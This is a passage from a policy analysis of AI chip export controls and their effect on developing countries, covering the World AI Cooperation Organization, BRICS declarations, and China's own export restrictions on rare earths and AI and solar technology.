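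Licences explain little of this pattern. Before November 2026, locally owned companies in Malaysia and Kenya could buy advanced chips without an American licence, because neither country was on the lists that required one and BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Yet Malaysia became one of the world's fastest-growing data centre markets and Kenya did not. The difference must come from something else, such as proximity to Singapore, cheap land, reliable power or investors' confidence that customers will come.

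The university cluster helps to separate these causes. Suppose the $54 million has to pay for itself over five years. With no interest, and with the chips busy all the time, each hour on one chip costs about $1.37, of which electricity is only 14 cents. From there, different problems raise the cost by very different amounts:

- If electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour instead of 10, the price of an hour rises by about a tenth.
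- If the university borrows the money at 15 per cent interest instead of 5, its yearly payments rise from about $12.5 million to $16.1 million. The difference is three times the whole electricity bill.
- If the chips are busy only 30 per cent of the time, because the power fails or too few people know how to use them, each useful hour costs about $4.25, roughly three times as much.

These figures leave out salaries, taxes and repairs, but the order probably holds for most buyers. The price of electricity matters less than its reliability. Skills matter more than they first seem to, because idle chips lose value almost as fast as busy ones. Borrowing costs are a heavy burden for poorer countries, which fits Pakistan and Egypt's emphasis on debt and finance when the UN debated the right to development.

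In his 2025 report on paying for AI capacity, Guterres also attributed gaps in that capacity mainly to a lack of money. A pooled facility or a subsidy for cloud services would help the least equipped countries far more than a change in American licensing rules.

Controls on China could affect third countries through prices. When Washington keeps Nvidia from selling to Chinese companies, more chips are left for other buyers, which should lower prices or shorten waiting times in the short run. In the long run, restrictions on China's chip factories may delay a cheaper Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Poorer countries could gain from the controls at first and lose later. Which effect is larger depends on how soon Chinese factories could have supplied the rest of the world without the controls.

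### Law, cost and hosting

The US restricts chip exports most severely to countries under a US arms embargo. China is the main target, but the group also includes poor countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan, where most buyers could not afford the chips anyway. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS has also restored licence requirements for two other groups of countries that it considers security risks. These include Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, whose buyers need a licence but may well get one.

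Cost is the main obstacle in most of Africa and in the poorer parts of Asia and Latin America. Kenya, Ghana and Bolivia can import leading chips without an American licence as long as the buyer has no Chinese parent and will not rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Their universities and companies lack affordable finance, dependable power and enough trained people to make full use of the chips. Chinese diplomats who blame American controls for the shortage of chips are mistaken, though these countries would have a real complaint if Washington restored national caps or closed off access to the best models.

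The US restricts Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil mainly because Chinese companies use, or might use, data centres there. These countries come closest to suffering the harm China describes, because they have the money and electricity to build data centres but must now ask Washington for chips they could previously just buy. Singapore is one of the richest countries, so its case is more about sovereignty than poverty. For the other four, how much the rule harms them will depend on how BIS treats applications from local buyers with no Chinese customers. If BIS approves these quickly, the countries will mainly lose Chinese business. If it is slow or often refuses, the rule will hold back their AI development for the sake of a dispute between the US and China.

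## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its audience

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China designed the intergovernmental body and will host its headquarters in the city. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026, had joined by then. WAICO's membership roughly indicates how many governments want to work with China on AI, though a government can want this without sharing China's view of chip controls.

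### From proposal to treaty

When Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Fudan University reports that President Xi Jinping took the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, in November 2025, and that China stepped up its preparations in June 2026.

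Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed with Chinese officials present on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Most sent an ambassador or other diplomat, but Brunei and Togo sent ministers, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members but did not name the latest one, Xinhua reported.

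Xi announced on 17 July that WAICO had "come into being". This was legally premature, because the agreement takes effect only after three states ratify it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and Guo said that China was the first state to do so, which left two more ratifications needed.

### What the agreement contains

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has described the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives the organisation four aims:

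- to develop AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all;
- to expand cooperation and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI;
- to narrow the AI divide by making AI technologies and services more accessible;
- to address the risks of AI together and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy systems.

The agreement comes closest to the chip dispute in its second aim, which resembles the "non-discriminatory business environment" in UN resolution 78/311. But an aim is weaker than a rule, and the United States has not joined the organisation. Magliveras reports no clause on export controls or technological barriers. Article 3 also limits the organisation to civilian AI, which gives Washington the same defence as the military exclusion in resolution 78/311.

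Under Article 3, the organisation will help countries build AI capacity, encourage joint research and open-source software, and coordinate national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It will also run a platform to match supply and demand among members. This platform is the function most relevant to compute, because a member with spare data-centre capacity could use it to find a member that needs some. But it would not increase the total number of processors, and American-designed chips in those data centres would remain subject to American rules.

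The agreement creates a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can meet when two-thirds of its members are present. It tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 could adopt a decision. China has no veto under the rules as Magliveras describes them.

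China could have much more influence at the start. If only three states have ratified when the organisation begins work, two can hold a meeting, and one can carry a decision if the other abstains. The Council still has to write its rules of procedure and financial regulations, so the countries that ratify early may set rules that affect everyone who joins later. Magliveras thinks such a small beginning would defeat the purpose of founding an international organisation.

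The Council will set the total that members contribute each year. Members will divide it using a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus one for the least developed. The Council may also take account of a member's level of development. With the Council's approval, the organisation can accept money from companies, individuals and other governments as well, provided the money does not distort its purposes. Chinese and American cloud companies could presumably both fund projects this way.

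Members have few obligations beyond the contributions. In July Xinhua reported that membership would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary restrictions on its AI development. A member can leave with a year's notice. These terms make it easier for countries friendly to the United States to sign, so signing is weak evidence that a government opposes American policy.

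The organisation's priorities have changed since Ma described them. Xinhua's report lists capacity-building first, through training, policy exchanges, technical cooperation and joint research. Matching supply and demand comes second, followed by support for the UN and its development goals. Drafting guidelines no longer comes first, although coordinating standards remains one of the functions in Article 3. The new order probably suits developing countries better, because many of them need trained staff more urgently than another set of guidelines.

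### What Xi offered in Shanghai

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi made three offers for the next five years. China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It would set up AI application centres with six regional groupings: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. It would also let 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system.

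Xi did not offer processors, data centres or time on Chinese processors, which are the kinds of compute at issue in the chip dispute. A country that uses MAZU benefits from the computing behind it, perhaps greatly, since an early flood warning can save many lives. But the country cannot use those processors to train a language model or run a hospital's software. The application centres might contain some computing equipment, though Xi did not say so, and the word "application" suggests that they will help people use existing AI.

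The offer provides 1,000 training places a year. If the 134 members of the Group of 77 shared them equally, each would get seven or eight. That is a modest number, but a few good engineers can make a difference where skills are scarce.

Xi made these offers to developing countries in general, without requiring them to join WAICO. India belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, Nigeria to the African Union, and Mexico to the Latin American group, so all three could take part in a centre without being WAICO members. Governments therefore have little reason to sign the agreement just to get the aid.

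Chinese compute reaches developing countries mainly through commercial sales. Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud supply computing infrastructure in South-East Asia, the Middle East and Africa, according to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a Fudan University report published for the Shanghai conference. American companies operate in many of the same markets. Microsoft, for example, has expanded its Azure cloud in South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia. These companies charge customers for what they use, so their services help a bank in Nairobi more than a public university with no budget for them.

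Brazil may go further than buying cloud services. It has been holding talks with China on cloud computing, semiconductors, digital infrastructure and critical minerals, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). Brazil can bargain with minerals that chipmakers and their suppliers want. Most African members of WAICO have less to offer, and talks about semiconductors are still far from deliveries.

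To illustrate the gap, Cai and Guan compare more than 4,400 data centres in the United States with about 260 in all of Africa. The number of data centres is a poor measure of compute, because one can hold a few racks of servers or a hundred thousand AI chips. By the same count, China has only 369, fewer than Germany or Britain, though it is second only to the United States in AI. The comparison still shows that Africa has little infrastructure to build on, whoever supplies the chips.

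The shortage of Chinese compute abroad is at least partly a result of the American controls. But Xi did not say in his speech that China would export more computing power if the controls ended, and he did not say how much it would supply.

### Who joined and who did not

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, lists the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July. The table shows the larger or better-known developing countries in each region. It also includes Singapore, a rich country, because it is important to computing in its region.

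| Region | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | Pakistan | India, Bangladesh |
| South-East Asia | Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam | Philippines, Singapore, Thailand |
| Middle East and North Africa | Algeria, Iran, Oman | Egypt, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa, Tanzania | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria |
| Latin America | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Argentina, Colombia, Mexico |

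One of the countries in the last column may have since become the 38th member. The rest of the list includes Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Georgia and most of Central Asia, but no member of the European Union or the G7.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China alone accounts for about 1.4 billion of those people, which makes the estimate weaker evidence of foreign support. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations took part in the conference, far more than the number of signatures. Many governments were evidently willing to listen to China without joining its organisation, at least so far.

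India's absence does the most damage to China's claim to speak for the Global South, since India has more people than any other country and an AI industry of its own. Cai and Guan cite India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples of developing states strong enough to seek their own path in AI. Of the four, only Brazil is on the list. The organisation seems to have appealed more to governments that need help with AI than to those that hope to offer it.

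The members also have different reasons to care about chip controls. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba are under American arms embargoes and have almost no prospect of an export licence, so they gain directly from any campaign against technology restrictions. The main obstacle for Kenya and Senegal is cost, while Malaysia and Indonesia now need American permission for many purchases. A common WAICO position on export controls would have to satisfy all of these governments.

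### Pax Silica and countries with ties to both sides

India did join an American project, Pax Silica, in February 2026. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from critical minerals through chips to data centres, among countries it trusts. The United Arab Emirates, like India a BRICS member, joined a month before India.

WAICO is open to every state, and its agreement sets no entry requirements. Pax Silica is more selective, and a country's value to it depends on what the country can contribute to the supply chain, such as minerals, factories, engineers or capital. This gives China a good argument about inclusion, since Togo can join WAICO but has little to offer a group of chipmaking countries. Pax Silica's selectivity also means that its members control far more of the equipment other countries want to buy than WAICO's members do.

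Membership of Pax Silica does not guarantee access either. Singapore was among its first members, but the November 2026 rule restricts it. The rule also restricts Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which joined WAICO, and Thailand, which did not. Joining either group seems to have made little difference to whether a country was restricted.

India chaired BRICS in 2026 and hosted a summit whose declaration China signed, while also working with the United States on supply chains. Brazil signed the WAICO agreement, but said only that it was monitoring the American rule that restricted Brazilian chip imports. Kazakhstan, Kenya, Indonesia and Vietnam joined WAICO and still do business with American technology companies.

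Cai and Guan say developing countries usually behave this way. A government may base its data-protection law on the European Union's, rent cloud services and models from American companies, and accept Chinese help with digital infrastructure. They consider this practical but warn that rules from different sources may not fit together and that the country's own regulators have to reconcile them. Such a government can join WAICO without giving up its other partners.

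### Access to AI in leaders' own words

Developing countries' leaders often describe access to AI in terms close to China's. At the BRICS summit in Brazil in July 2025, leaders declared that all countries, whatever their level of economic development, have a right to benefit from, develop and use AI, D'Auria reported on the website of Brazil's BRICS presidency. China's 2023 initiative contains nearly the same claim, an equal right to develop AI. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil said that new technologies needed "fair, inclusive, and equitable" governance and that AI should not be a privilege of the few.

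India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates also belong to BRICS, so China can say they have accepted the principle. A year later, none of them was on WAICO's list of members. They evidently saw no contradiction in supporting an equal right to AI while staying out of the organisation China created to promote it.

Representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February 2026, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. They agreed that countries should share the benefits of AI widely and adopted voluntary principles on access, trust and cooperation. Support for wider access therefore extends well beyond the governments that signed up in Shanghai, and China is not its only leader.

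In Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said that he appreciated China's leadership in founding WAICO and thought the organisation could become a leading international institution for AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Both remarks were about who takes part in governing AI, but a country could take part and still need a licence to buy chips.

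Other speakers were more worried about regulation. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He argued that countries must first be able to seize the technology's opportunities and take part in the global AI economy. He added that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with other countries, including China. However, Mongolia was not among the 37 states that had signed the agreement by the end of July.

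His worry has a practical basis. A small company in a country with no AI industry may have to pay lawyers and auditors before it earns anything, while a large foreign company can spread the same costs over millions of customers. Cai and Guan see this risk in countries that copy the European Union's AI law to gain access to the EU market. They write that many developing countries' most urgent needs are in farming, health, education and digital identity, and that the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models usually matter less to them.

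This complaint is not aimed at American chip controls, and it could be a problem for China. The day before Enkhbayar spoke, Xi called for measures to keep AI under human control. A government that wants to develop first and regulate later may like China's training courses but resist the safety rules that China says it wants. WAICO's promise not to impose unnecessary restrictions avoids this conflict for now.

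### The New Delhi summit

In May 2026, BRICS foreign ministers called for international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The group's science academies complained in INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026) that AI capability was "concentrated in a few countries and firms". China is presumably one of those countries, so the complaint is awkward for Beijing to use.

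BRICS leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September and recognised that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development for all, according to Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026) reported that Xi used the summit to propose an open-source AI community to promote cooperation on large language models, applications and training. This offer, too, was of software and skills, and Cai and Guan write that with open models, "free to download is emphatically not free to use".

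Another passage of the declaration came closer to China's trade complaint. Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026) reported that the leaders expressed serious concern about unilateral tariff and non-tariff measures, which they said distort trade and conflict with World Trade Organization rules. An export licence is a non-tariff measure, so a Chinese official could cite the passage against chip controls, though the leaders were probably thinking mainly of tariffs and barriers to their own exports.

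To support China's case against the controls, a government would have to say that American restrictions on AI chips are wrong or ask Washington to lift them. Lula, Tokayev and Enkhbayar did neither in the remarks above. China's 2024 resolution on peaceful uses won 105 votes but did not mention AI.

Governments that have not criticised the US controls do not necessarily agree with them. Calling for wider access to AI has no downside for a government and may bring aid from both China and the United States. Criticising the controls could make Washington less willing to approve licences or investment, and the government would gain little if China were the main beneficiary. Some leaders may privately share China's view but see no advantage in saying so. Governments have publicly expressed broad support for wider access, but much less for ending the controls.

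### Inclusion or dependence

Magliveras thinks China is filling a gap left by the UN, where governments are not negotiating a treaty to regulate AI. He argues that if WAICO could agree on its own rules, the UN would find them hard to ignore. He also calls the organisation a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. Both descriptions seem right. Countries that have had little say in AI governance would get a vote in WAICO's Council, but the organisation's founding agreement, headquarters and first projects come mostly from China.

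SESEC is more concerned about technical standards. It compares the organisation to China's Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether an open membership will produce real variety or lead countries to adopt Chinese standards in practice. Most members have limited technology of their own, so even without coercion they may find it easiest to accept whatever standards come with the training and equipment. For example, an official who learned to test AI on Chinese software would naturally write procurement rules that the software could meet.

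Cai and Guan write that large foreign technology companies, both American and Chinese, tend to tie customers to their data standards, models and platforms. A health ministry that has built its records system on Microsoft's or Huawei's cloud will find it expensive to move. Having both companies in the market gives the ministry some bargaining power. If American controls leave Chinese cloud companies without enough good chips to compete, they could make developing countries more dependent on American suppliers, which is a better argument for China than most of those its diplomats use.

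The same reasoning limits what China can claim for its own projects. Another supplier helps a country to the extent that the country can switch away from it. Cai and Guan recommend that developing countries put clauses against lock-in into their contracts with foreign partners, and that governments create a multilateral fund to build AI capacity. They judge inclusion by "capability provision" rather than representation. By this standard, a country gains when it can evaluate models, build datasets and get computing power. Xi's July offers would help with evaluation and datasets, mainly through training, but would do little to provide computing power.

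Cai and Guan also doubt that the Global South will act as a bloc. They say it is "unlikely to coalesce into an institutionalized third pole" in the near term, because its members differ too much in capability, technological dependencies and the rules they want. Stronger countries such as India and Brazil want competitive industries and influence over standards, while weaker ones need electricity, infrastructure and finance. This conclusion is notable because Chinese diplomats regularly present their positions as those of the Global South, and it came from a university in Shanghai in the month that China founded WAICO there.

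They instead expect looser groups of countries to cooperate on particular problems, including the cost of computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. A group formed around the cost of computing power might well ask Washington to issue licences faster. It would also have reason to ask Huawei and Alibaba for lower prices, and to ask Beijing why a five-year programme for developing countries included no computing power.

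## China's own restrictions on technology exports

China also restricts exports of technology that other countries want. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026), an opinion column published the day after Xi's July speech in Shanghai, contrasts Xi's offer to help other countries develop AI with Beijing's tighter control of the technologies it values most. This criticism fits some Chinese measures much better than others, because they range from worldwide licence rules to bans on supplying a few American defence companies.

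### Rare earths

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. In April 2025 it began to require a licence to export seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. That requirement is still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

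China's Ministry of Commerce went much further on 9 October 2025, when it claimed authority over goods made abroad. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for shipments between foreign countries of certain magnets, parts containing them, and metals used to coat chips. The requirement would apply if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the item's value, or if the manufacturer had used certain Chinese technologies for processing rare earths. A Vietnamese factory selling a $200 motor part to Kenya would need Beijing's permission if the part's magnets contained 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium.

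These were China's first export controls on foreign-made goods, according to *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), a client note from the law firm Jones Day. The note compares them to the foreign direct product rule, which Washington uses for chips, and to the American "de minimis" rule on foreign products with some American content. MOFCOM has condemned this kind of extraterritorial reach as "long-arm jurisdiction", including in response to blacklistings that Washington announced the day before China's notice.

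In principle, MOFCOM would refuse licences for foreign armed forces and for uses that could improve "potential military capabilities". It would decide case by case on goods for AI research with potential military uses and on goods for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, a category that includes all the leading AI chips. Exports for emergency medicine and disaster relief would need no licence. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), objected that the October controls cover many commercial items "without reference to their national security applications". Chinese officials make much the same complaint about American chip rules.

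The rules on foreign-made goods have never taken effect. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, but after Xi met President Trump in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, gives 11 January as the new start date.

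The American rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies is suspended until the same day. Both governments evidently use these controls as leverage in trade negotiations, which weakens the security case for them, because a tariff agreement does not make it safer to sell magnets to an arms manufacturer.

### Bans on named buyers

Some Chinese export controls specifically target the United States. In a 2024 notice, China said it would in principle not allow exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, several of which chipmakers need. China suspended that clause in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items*). A separate clause banning dual-use exports to American military users remains in force (Global Times, 2026, *China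 extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*).

In 2026 Beijing increasingly used lists of companies to restrict exports. In February MOFCOM (2026) banned dual-use exports to 20 organisations that it said were helping to strengthen Japan's armed forces. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and other companies to its list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, according to PBS's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions on tech giants*. MOFCOM responded on 22 June by banning dual-use exports to ten American companies.

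The ten US entities that China added to its export control list include Oshkosh Defense, Teal Drones and two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The ban on supplying them with Chinese dual-use goods also applies to people outside China, so a distributor in Malaysia, for example, is barred from passing such goods on to any of the ten. MOFCOM (2026) calls all ten "military-related". That may be true, but banning supplies to the rare-earth companies also hampers competitors of China's own industry. Beijing accuses Washington of overstretching national security when it does the same.

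On 23 July the European Union added 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong to its Russia sanctions list, and a day later MOFCOM (2026) restricted exports to 14 European organisations. The matching numbers suggest that Beijing was retaliating more than assessing what each buyer might do with Chinese goods.

### The draft controls on AI and solar technology

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone until the government relaxed the order. Around the same time, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best Chinese models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a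 Reuters report in The Straits Times. The officials discussed both closed models and those anyone can download, though two of Reuters' sources said that any limits might apply only to future models.

Such limits could undermine Beijing's presentation of its open-source models as a development tool for lower-income countries, as Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* pointed out. What followed was milder than the July report suggested. On 16 October MOFCOM and the science ministry published a draft revision of China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. It adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* and Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, describe four levels of control:

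- Foreign users could reach any Chinese model through websites, apps and other online services without an export licence. Technology that developers have already released as open source would also be exempt.
- New open-source releases, and Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, could qualify for automatic licences.
- MOFCOM could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or with certain world-leading capabilities. It could also restrict some technologies for designing AI chips.
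- The draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for national defence or critical infrastructure.

On 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final version takes effect, exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies.

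The draft resembles the part of the American AI Diffusion Rule that dealt with models. Both set a size threshold, exempt published models and do not restrict online use. Under the draft, a clinic in Nairobi could keep using the best Chinese model over the internet, but MOFCOM could stop it from running a closed model on its own server. That would matter if Kenyan law required patient records to stay in the country. The Chinese draft is fairer in one respect, because it would apply the same rules to every country, whereas the Diffusion Rule gave 18 countries better terms.

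MOFCOM's reasons for the draft also bear on the safety case for chip controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry partly wanted to prevent misuse of systems that can write malicious software on their own. The ministry also said the controls would help keep AI "under human control". In July, Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina that it was unclear whether the talk of export controls came from concern about alignment or from fear of leaking know-how. Either way, Beijing now officially accepts that a government may restrict AI exports for safety, so it can no longer reject that reasoning altogether, though it can still argue that the American controls are excessive or dishonest.

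Twelve of the 40 technologies concern solar power, and restricting them is harder to defend on security grounds. The draft would ban exports of the technology for making perovskite solar modules, a newer and potentially more efficient type. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, says the list protects China's "economic and technological rights and interests". This is a normal aim for a government, but an economic one. The ban would prevent other countries from using Chinese technology to manufacture these modules, in order to protect Chinese companies' lead.

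Products made with the listed technologies would generally remain free to export, so the same country could still import solar panels and, if China had enough supply, AI chips. The United States, by contrast, often restricts both the technology and the products made with it.

### Nvidia chips that China turned down

China has also refused chips that Washington was willing to let it buy. American officials let sales of Nvidia's H20 resume in the summer of 2025, and on 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. In September the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another processor Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

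China's response to the H200, a much better chip, was more mixed. In January 2026, a month after Trump agreed to allow its sale, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been turning the chip away and that officials had told companies to buy it only when necessary. Beijing approved some purchases later that month.

These refusals weaken the claim that the United States is denying the Chinese people their right to development. When Beijing blocks chip imports, it deprives the Chinese engineers and companies that wanted to buy them. Under the 1986 Declaration, their own government has the primary responsibility for realizing that right, so a Chinese start-up that lost its H200 order at customs would have a complaint against Beijing before it had one against Washington.

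China's refusal of Nvidia chips does not refute the claim, however. Nvidia had weakened the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D to comply with American rules, and a buyer can reject a weaker chip while still objecting to a ban on better ones. Washington's reversals over the H20 also gave Beijing reason to distrust the supply, since laboratories that build their systems around a foreign chip could suddenly lose access to it. Refusing the chips may be a sensible way to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

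But this defence means that the harm is partly China's own choice. If Beijing thinks its companies can do without H200s for the sake of a domestic industry, it must consider the loss bearable. The remaining complaint is about Nvidia's best processors and chipmaking equipment, which the United States has not offered to sell to China.

### China's defence, measure by measure

In October 2025, MOFCOM defended the rare-earth controls as serving peace and non-proliferation. It said they were "not export bans", because every compliant application for civil use would be approved. It also accused the United States of a double standard, noting that the American control list covers more than 3,000 items and China's about 900. In October 2026, it said the AI and solar revision was routine and aimed at no particular country.

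| Measure | Does it affect developing countries? | Civilian use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rare earths, April 2025 | Yes | Licensed case by case | In force |
| Foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths, October 2025 | Yes, as buyers and manufacturers | MOFCOM promised approval | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Gallium and other materials to the US, 2024 | No | Refused in principle | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
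| Ten American companies, June 2026 | Only as resellers | Banned, with exceptions on application | In force |
| AI and solar technology, October 2026 | Yes | Mostly free, some licensed, some banned | Draft, with registration required |

China adopted all of these controls unilaterally. MOFCOM says it notified some governments before the October 2025 notice, but notifying governments falls well short of including them in the decision. China's peaceful-uses resolution at the UN describes multilateral, non-discriminatory agreements as the best way to address proliferation, and none of these controls came from such an agreement.

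The promise about civilian use is the most useful part of the defence for developing countries, provided MOFCOM keeps it. The ministry gave no figures for refusals or delays. China's 2024 working paper dismissed a similar defence of American controls based on low refusal rates. By that reasoning, a promise of approval is a weak defence of China's own controls.

The ministry said it was targeting no country only in reference to the AI and solar draft, and that is accurate. The same claim would be false for the ban on gallium exports to the United States. MOFCOM's own English headline for the February measures reads "Export Control Measures Targeting Japan".

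China's strongest defence is that others imposed restrictions first. The Pentagon blacklisted Alibaba before MOFCOM banned exports to the ten American companies, and the EU's sanctions also came before China's response. In the three weeks before the October 2025 notice, the United States had extended its restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies, which MOFCOM said affected thousands of Chinese firms. International law allows a state to answer a breach with proportionate countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, but only against the state responsible, and a rule requiring a licence for Vietnamese motor parts bound for Kenya is not aimed at the United States.

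Retaliation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the restrictions serve non-proliferation, though MOFCOM often gives both reasons in the same sentence. Oshkosh Defense was no more likely to misuse Chinese components after the Pentagon blacklisted Alibaba than before. If retaliation explains the timing of the restrictions, non-proliferation probably explains little beyond their legal form.

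### Is China still a developing country?

China has the world's second-largest economy and some of its leading AI companies. In the same DigiChina collection, Johanna Costigan calls China's claim to belong to the developing world "increasingly strained". Tan cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, which ranks China first in high-impact research in 69 of 74 critical technologies. Even the Chinese analysts in Global Times' report on the October draft justify the new controls by saying that China, which used to rely on imported technology, now exports it as well.

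Chinese officials reply that the total size of an economy is a poor measure of how its people live. In 2024 output per person in China was about $13,000, less than a sixth of the American figure, and Shanghai remains much richer than the inland provinces. As a concession, Premier Li Qiang said in September 2025 that China would not seek new special treatment in negotiations at the World Trade Organization, where developing countries can ask for easier terms, but the government maintains that China is still a developing country.

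Both sides have a point, but the label matters less than they make it seem. The right to development belongs to every person and people, so Chinese citizens would keep it even if their country became as rich as Switzerland. An equal right to develop AI would also belong to both rich and poor states.

China's status matters more to two other parts of its argument. China has a much weaker claim than Sierra Leone to the help for developing countries described in Article 4 of the 1986 Declaration. China also presents itself as a spokesman for the Global South, but its interests in AI are often those of a supplier. Countries without rare-earth refineries or large AI laboratories need both China and the United States to keep selling to them, so on export controls they may have more in common with each other than with China.

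### Consistency and soundness

Whether China follows its own principles is a separate question from whether those principles are correct. Critics often conflate the two when they treat China's export controls as a refutation of its argument.

China's record of following its own principles on export controls is poor, though not in every case. It accepts that states may control dual-use goods where necessary, so having export controls is consistent with its position. It departs from that position when it claims authority over goods made abroad, bans exports to a country by name or restricts solar technology to keep a commercial lead, since it condemns the United States for the same practices. The AI draft is closer to China's principles because it would not affect most developing countries' use of Chinese models.

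The second issue does not depend on China's conduct. Suppose that Kenya, which controls no comparable technology, told the UN that American chip rules violated the right to development. Its argument would rest on the same premises as China's, about what the right includes and whether the security reasons for the rules are good enough. Critics could not rebut Kenya by pointing to China's restrictions on dysprosium exports, and those restrictions do not make the premises false when China states them either.

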